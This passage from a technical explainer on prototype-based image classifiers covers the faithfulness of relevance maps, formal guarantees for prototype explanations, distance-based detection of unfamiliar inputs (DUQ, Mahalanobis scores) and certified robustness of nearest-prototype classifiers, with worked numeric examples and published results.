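which is zero only when the maps are identical. For an image of two pixels, with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 in one map and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, it is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Averaged over 100 test images from MNIST, the divergence was 0.749 for ProtoPNet and 0.130 for KMEx. On STL-10, it was 2.598 and 0.461.

The paper's measure of faithfulness compares each model's map with the ResNet34's. KMEx shares most of the calculation behind its maps with that network. ProtoPNet's map can differ from the ResNet34's and still describe ProtoPNet's own predictions correctly. The maps of two ordinary networks trained from different random starts would also differ somewhat, and measuring that difference would give these numbers a useful baseline. The comparison matters most to someone who wants to explain a network already in use. Even then,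 KMEx's 0.130 shows that changing only the last step changes the map.

To test robustness, the paper replaces pixels with white noise, starting with the least relevant, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the map is right, the probability should stay high until the important pixels are replaced. On MNIST, the area under the curve was 0.572 for ProtoPNet, 0.401 for KMEx and 0.397 for the ResNet34. ProtoPNet also scored higher than KMEx on the faces (0.698 against 0.616), but slightly lower on STL-10 (0.445 against 0.454) and on the line drawings (0.667 against 0.686).

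ProtoPNet's lead on MNIST is a point in favour of joint training, since KMEx does nothing to make its maps more robust. But the area also depends on the network's robustness to noise. A network whose confidence stays high when random pixels are removed will score well even with a useless map. The paper plots curves for random removal on three of the datasets, and the area between the map's curve and the random curve would be a better measure of the map. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's curve was below its random curve, so removing the supposedly least relevant pixels did more harm than removing pixels at random.

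### Similarities that guarantee a prediction

A relevance map doesn't tell us whether the prototypes on display are enough to settle the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, define "enough" precisely. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's similarities to prototypes such that every image for which those facts hold gets the same prediction. If E is the set and c is the predicted class, then for every possible image x,

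if the facts in E hold for x, the network assigns x to c

Earlier work on guaranteed explanations fixed some of the pixels instead, which requires computationally intensive automated provers and gives users a list of pixels to interpret.

Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented network that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
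|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network chooses the royal. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would show that the bird has a royal's beak. But in another image, the royal's beak could again have a similarity of 8 while the emperor's beak has 6 and its neck patch 7. The emperor would then score 137 to the royal's 115, so the network would choose the emperor, but the explanation would still show only the royal's beak.

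We can fix this by going down the ranking and adding prototypes until the prediction is certain. Every unlisted similarity must lie between zero and the lowest one listed. To check a rival class, we set each unlisted similarity to whichever end of that range helps the rival most. With only the royal's beak listed, the others can be as high as 8, and the emperor could win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch limits the rest to 3, and the emperor can then score at most 81 to the royal's 95, so two similarities are enough.

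The second prototype is evidence for the wrong species. It belongs in the explanation because it shows that nothing else in the image matched better than 3. An interface that shows only prototypes of the predicted class would leave it out.

A large network needs a long list for the same reason. The woodpecker's two strong matches added 10.891 to its score. This example assumes that weights are 1 within a species and 0 elsewhere, and that no other woodpecker prototype ranks highly. A rival with none of its ten prototypes on the list could score up to ten times the lowest listed similarity, so the list has to continue down to a similarity of about 1.09 to rule out such a rival. It must therefore include every prototype, of any species, within a squared distance of about 0.51 of some patch, which could mean hundreds of the 2,000 prototypes.

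### Bounds from the triangle inequality

A shorter explanation may be possible because the prototypes' positions are known. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it can't also be close to another that is far from the first. For a patch embedding z and prototypes p and q, with d for distance, the triangle inequality gives

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

In the earlier two-class example, the prototypes of A and B are 4 apart, so an input at a distance of 1 from A must be between 3 and 5 from B. ProtoPNet's formula then gives a similarity of 0.69 to A and at most 0.11 to B, so with equal weights the distance to A alone guarantees that the model predicts A. An input at a distance of 2.5 from A could be as close as 1.5 to B, so we would also need its distance to B to determine the prediction. A single distance is enough here only if it is less than 2, half the distance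 between the prototypes.

Soria and colleagues get tighter bounds by combining distances. The input at (1, 1) lies √2 from A and √10 from B. Only two points in the plane are at those distances from A and B, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both lie on a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0). The input's distance to a third prototype at (1, 5) must therefore be between 4 and 6, whereas the triangle inequality with A alone allows anything from 3.7 to 6.5. In more dimensions, spheres replace the circles.

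The algorithm adds pairs of patches and prototypes until these bounds guarantee the prediction, then removes any pair the guarantee doesn't need. Photographs with many patches remain difficult because ProtoPNet takes each prototype's best match from anywhere in the grid, so knowing that one patch shows a woodpecker's head doesn't rule out a sparrow's wing in another.

### How many similarities a guarantee takes

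Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, initially with ten prototypes per class. Going down the ranking, they needed the following numbers of prototypes on average:

| Images | Initial prototypes | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
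| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200 birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

The distance bounds helped on CIFAR-10, where the network has a single patch per image. Correct predictions needed 6.6 distances on average, and incorrect ones needed 19.4. On the bird images, correct predictions needed 671 pairs of patches and prototypes. The bounds didn't help with incorrect predictions, which needed all 98,000 pairs.

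Soria's group concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. For CIFAR-100 and the birds, the averages are so high that ten prototypes are probably almost never enough. The average for the cars doesn't establish the conclusion for that dataset. Correct predictions there need 12.3 prototypes on average, but most could need fewer than ten if a few need many more.

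The standard is also very strict, because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of similarities within the bounds, including combinations that no photograph could produce. If real images rarely match ten sparrow prototypes and a woodpecker's head strongly at once, a shorter list might predict the network's answer almost perfectly. To estimate how well it does, one could find real images with nearly the same top ten similarities and count how often the network gives them the same class.

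Incorrect predictions needed more similarities in every comparison, so a long list might serve as a warning. But predictions with a narrow margin between the top two scores also tend to need a long list, and that margin is much easier to compute. The list would be worth the extra work only if its length identified errors that the margin misses.

### Designs that need fewer prototypes

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that use other kinds of similarity. For cosine similarity, the bounds use the angle between vectors as the distance, because angles satisfy the triangle inequality and one minus the cosine does not. For example, if two vectors are 90 degrees apart and a third lies halfway between them, one minus the cosine is 1 for the outer pair but about 0.29 for each 45-degree step, or 0.58 in total.

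The table gives the average number of prototypes needed, using the shorter of two methods for PIP-Net and the ranking for the others:

| Network | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pet | CUB-200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |

TesNet's figure for the pets comes from its reported share of 4.4% of the prototypes, assuming ten per class.

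The prototypes PIP-Net shows account well for its decisions because of its last layer. That layer's weights are never negative and most are zero, so only a few prototypes can affect the score of any class. PIP-Net's similarities also can't exceed 1, which limits what an unlisted prototype could add. Developers could make the same design choices in other networks.

The numbers vary a lot between images and between trained networks. PIP-Net's average of 18 prototypes on the birds has a standard deviation of 38. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on the birds and 199 on the flowers here, whereas the overall averages in the earlier paper were 239 and 288. *Beyond L2* notes that merging or pruning prototypes after training would shorten the lists. On the birds, the calculations with distance bounds exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian network, whereas going down the ranking took about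 two seconds or less.

### Showing only the nearest prototypes

KMEx doesn't need a long list of prototypes to explain a prediction, because the nearest centroid determines it. The KMEx paper says that only the closest prototype is required as the explanation. The same is true of Deep Nearest Centroids. This advantage over ProtoPNet doesn't depend on when the prototypes were learned.

Showing only the nearest prototype leaves out how close the decision was. If the nearest centroid is at a distance of 5.0, the explanation looks the same whether the nearest centroid of another class is at 5.1 or 50. Also showing the closest centroid of the runner-up class, with both distances, would fix this with little extra effort.

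The top few matches aren't enough to explain a ProtoPNet prediction, but an interface can compare two species without showing hundreds of prototypes. If the weights are 1 within a species and 0 elsewhere, each species' score is exactly the sum of its ten similarities. Showing these similarities for the predicted species and the runner-up lets a user see why the image scored higher for one than for the other. Another image with the same twenty values could still get a different prediction, because a third species could score higher.

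## Using distance to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A classifier has to assign every input to one of its classes, even an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a network trained on digits will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit, possibly with high confidence. Apart from explanation, the benefit researchers most often claim for centroids is that distances to them can reveal such inputs.

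A softmax probability can fail to show that an input is unfamiliar, because it depends only on the gap between the squared distances. In the two-class example, with centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 0), an input at (1, 20) has squared distances of 401 and 409, so class A gets the same probability, 0.9997, as it does for the input at (1, 1). But the input at (1, 1) is 1.4 from its nearest centroid, while the one at (1, 20) is 20.0 away. If training examples of class A rarely lie more than 3 from their centroid, a developer can set the system to reject the input at (1, 20). A distance head of this kind doesn't help users recognise unfamiliar inputs if they see only the probability.

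Some classification heads keep part of the distance information. PB&J's similarity falls to zero as distance grows, so a distant input gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) use this decline in similarity to explain why several prototype networks detect unfamiliar inputs well. They add that PIP-Net also does well with a similarity based on dot products, so the decline can't be the whole explanation.

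### DUQ and feature collapse

The best-known network built for this purpose is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It scores each class c by

K_c = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where z is the embedding, W_c is a learned matrix for the class, e_c is the class centroid, n is the number of entries in the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is also the measure of certainty.

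Suppose the matrices leave the embedding unchanged, n is 2 and σ is 1. The input at (1, 1) then scores 0.61 for A and 0.08 for B, while the input at (1, 20) scores less than 10⁻⁴³ for both. DUQ doesn't divide the scores by their total, so they can all be low at once.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If y is the correct class,

loss = −log K_y − Σ_{c≠y} log(1 − K_c)

The first term is the squared distance to the correct centroid, divided by 2nσ², so it pulls embeddings towards that centroid, much like Yang's prototype loss. The other terms push embeddings away from the wrong centroids. The centroids are running averages, like those of Deep Nearest Centroids, with a momentum between 0.99 and 0.999. Without a further constraint, they move farther apart with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large weights in the encoder.

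This loss controls only where the encoder places the training images. Unfamiliar inputs may still end up near a centroid, a failure that van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. Suppose the raw inputs have two coordinates and only the first distinguishes the classes. An encoder that drops the second coordinate classifies just as well, but it sends (1, 20) to (1, 0), at a distance of 1 from A's centroid. This is a fault if the second coordinate is a medical reading whose abnormal values should raise an alarm, but not if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The encoder can't learn from the class labels which case applies.

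DUQ's remedy is a gradient penalty,

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how quickly the sum of the scores changes as the image x changes. The penalty discourages values both below and above 1. A penalty only on high values would permit an encoder whose output does not depend on its input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared these options on two interleaved crescents of points. With no penalty, or with one only on high values, the network's certainty remained high in places far from any training point. With the two-sided penalty, its certainty was high only near the data.

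They admit that their argument for the penalty is speculative, since the penalty doesn't require sensitivity at right angles to the gradient. In the example, the scores could change at the required rate along the first coordinate and not at all along the second, and (1, 20) would still land beside A. The penalty also slows training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 103 seconds with it, 27 without it and 21 for a softmax network.

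### Detection scores

To test a detector, researchers mix test images from the training dataset with images from another dataset and check whether the familiar ones get higher certainty. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, the first dataset in each heading is the familiar one:

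| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| PB&J | 0.951 | – |
| Softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Five softmax networks combined | 0.861 | 0.933 |

With clothing as the familiar dataset, the softmax network ranks about 16% of pairs wrongly and DUQ about 5%. Sit and colleagues use an input's similarity to the nearest class centroid as PB&J's score, and take the DUQ and softmax figures from the earlier paper, which used the same three-layer encoder. They call their test preliminary. With digits as the familiar dataset and clothing as the unfamiliar, PB&J reached 0.992, but their softmax network already reached 0.984.

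On the clothing images, the gradient penalty added only 0.007, about as much as scores varied between runs, and PB&J did almost as well without one. Most of the improvement there must have come from measuring distance. On the photographs, DUQ needed the penalty to detect house numbers better than the softmax network, and did worse without it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10's classes are more varied, which makes the encoder more likely to map more kinds of image onto each centroid. The penalty also lowered DUQ's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

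### Harder tests

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call these pairs of datasets notably difficult, but a person can tell a shirt from a digit, or a frog from a house number, at a glance. Later benchmarks separate such cases from harder ones. *OpenOOD*, a widely used collection of tests, counts MNIST and SVHN as "far" from CIFAR-10, according to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024). Its "near" datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are also small photographs but mostly show other kinds of object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports these AUROCs for the highest softmax probability:

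| Training images | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 |

Far datasets are usually easier, though not for CIFAR-100, and progress on them may not carry over to near ones. On the full ImageNet, a method called ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the embedding, raised the far score from 0.852 to 0.937 but the near score only from 0.760 to 0.774. All the DUQ and PB&J results above are for far datasets or similarly easy ones, so they are weak evidence about whether these methods would flag, for example, a bird species missing from the training classes.

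DUQ also proved hard to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet50 encoder. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. With this change, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, DUQ scored 0.836 on an encoder trained beforehand and 0.887 when all parts were trained together. Joint training seems to have helped, but the second score had a standard deviation of 0.063. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces both DUQ's penalty and its encoder. The new encoder is designed to limit how much it can stretch or shrink distances, so training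 doesn't have to enforce this.

### Distances from a finished softmax network

Nobody has to train a network with centroids in order to measure distances to them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a finished softmax network. They compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their class means. Their certainty score is

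M = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which accounts for the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at the same Euclidean distance from A's mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.25 and 4. The second point is more suspicious because embeddings rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

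Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that if the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for every class, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax head. But a softmax head can also fit embeddings of many other shapes, so using one doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian. Their experiments support the score better, because assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as using the original head.

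They tested it with a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset:

| Score | AUROC | House numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted image | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted image, several layers | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, the plain score also accepts nearly half of the house numbers, despite its AUROC of 0.939. The adjustment changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score before measuring it. The last version also combines the scores from several layers. Earlier layers may keep differences that the final embedding has lost, so using them can reduce the effects of feature collapse without retraining. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) also uses several layers, comparing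 an image with class prototypes from them by cosine similarity.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that the refinements to the Mahalanobis score need tuning on the unfamiliar dataset or a third one, which a developer may not have. Lee and colleagues had already claimed that training images alone are enough to choose the settings without losing performance. The plain score needs no such tuning, and it improved on its softmax baseline by 0.040, whereas DUQ improved on its softmax baseline by 0.021. The encoders differed, so this doesn't prove that the Mahalanobis score is better, but it makes it hard to credit DUQ's gain to joint training. For distinguishing clothing from digits, van Amersfoort and colleagues list a Mahalanobis result of 0.942, close to DUQ's 0.955, though the two results again came from different networks.

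The plain score was less reliable on ImageNet, where its results varied a lot between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every embedding to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. This method had the best average result across many networks of all the methods tested. Its rate of wrongly accepting unfamiliar images was 7 percentage points lower than that of ViM, the previous best.

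In DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), as *probly* (2026) describes it, a developer trains the network with spectral normalisation and only afterwards fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. A low density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, while an even spread of softmax probabilities indicates an ambiguous one, such as a 3 that looks like an 8. DUQ uses a single score for both. In the CIFAR-100 test described earlier, DDU scored 0.896 and DUQ 0.887, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.063. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, which reports these scores, proposes a method that competes with both, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

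DDU's result suggests that detection depends on an encoder that preserves differences between inputs, and that the centroids can be added after training. *OpenOOD* (2022) also found that methods applied after training generally did better than methods that changed training. A fair test of joint training would hold the network design fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) does this for 56 ways of training a ResNet50 on ImageNet, applying 21 detectors to each. Comparing DUQ and Deep Nearest Centroids with softmax networks in the same way, on near datasets, would show whether learning centroids during training improves detection.

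### Guarantees against small changes

To detect unfamiliar inputs, an encoder must not shrink the differences between inputs too much, and to resist tampering, it must not stretch them. Hoffmann's group moved ProtoPNet's matches by making pixel changes too small to notice. Nearest-prototype classifiers have a guarantee against small changes, but it applies only in the space where they measure distance.

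Let d⁺ be the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the input moves by r, the triangle inequality limits the change in each distance to r. A wrong prototype therefore can't become the nearest while r is less than

margin = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

For the input at (1, 1), the margin is (3.16 − 1.41)/2, or 0.87. The true distance to the boundary is slightly greater. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the fact that the boundary between two prototypes is flat, which gives a distance of

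(‖z − w⁻‖² − ‖z − w⁺‖²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the two prototypes. Here it is 8/8, or exactly 1. When there are more prototypes, they find the exact distance by solving a series of optimisation problems. They also exclude changes that would take a pixel outside its permitted range, which enlarges the guaranteed region.

The same formula gives a guaranteed radius of 1 for the input at (1, 20), which is as far from the boundary as (1, 1) but unlike anything in the training data. A developer therefore can't use the guaranteed radius to detect unfamiliar inputs.

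Saralajew and colleagues extend the guarantee to networks that combine many prototypes. Take similarities of the form exp(−distance/σ), and let each class score be a weighted average of them. If the correct class scores p and its closest rival scores q, no movement shorter than

(σ/2) · log(p/q)

can change the prediction. The reason is that moving by r changes every similarity by a factor of at most exp(r/σ). With one prototype per class, this formula reduces to the margin above. Their full network, CBC (Classification-by-Components), also lets the absence of a prototype count as evidence for a class, and they prove a longer version of the bound for it.

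They tested CBC on MNIST without an encoder, comparing it with generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), Sato and Yamada's method. The changes had a total size of up to 1, which is equivalent to changing 100 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range each:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
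| CBC trained to raise the bound | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

The guarantees cover far fewer images than survived the attacks. Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's low figure to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which loosens the bound each time. Training to raise the bound increased the share of images with a guarantee but made the network slightly easier to attack. All three also classify digits much less accurately than networks with an encoder, which exceed 99% accuracy.

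### Carrying the guarantee through the encoder

Adding an encoder restores the accuracy, but Saralajew and colleagues state that their analysis, and therefore the guarantee, then applies only in the embedding space. A tiny change in the pixels can move the embedding a long way, so a wide margin between prototypes may not protect against small changes to the image.

The guarantee extends to the image if the encoder has a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much it stretches distances. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a radius of ε in the embedding space guarantees a radius of ε/L in the input. If the embedding is at distance 1 from the boundary and the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most 10, any change to the image smaller than 0.1 can't move the embedding across the boundary. Shrinking the whole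 embedding space doesn't enlarge the input radius, because halving every coordinate halves both L and ε.

Computing L exactly is impractical for deep networks, so Khan and colleagues encourage a low value during training. They add random noise to each image and penalise the encoder if the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image did. They train the encoder with a softmax head, freeze it, and only then fit one GLVQ prototype per class. On MNIST, they attacked the trained model by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the loss, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The constrained network with prototypes still classified about 53% of the digits correctly, while every unconstrained network's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

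This robustness was measured in experiments but is not guaranteed. After training, the encoder exceeded the limit for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 40%, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only three kinds of attack, with a single random start each.

Prototypes resisted some attacks better than a softmax head on the same unconstrained encoder. The encoder was trained without prototypes, so joint training can't explain the difference. With one prototype per class, both heads have linear boundaries, so the prototypes must have either placed the boundaries better or made the attacks less effective. The attacks may have been less effective because they used a different loss for each head.

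Voráček and Hein don't need to limit an encoder because they state their guarantee in a different distance, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS compares two images through several layers of a fixed network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Khan and colleagues report that Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed its predictions for 40.5% of test images against changes up to a set LPIPS distance. LPIPS is closer to human judgement than pixel differences are, but a neural network still computes it, so a change that nobody would notice could be large in LPIPS and fall outside the guarantee.
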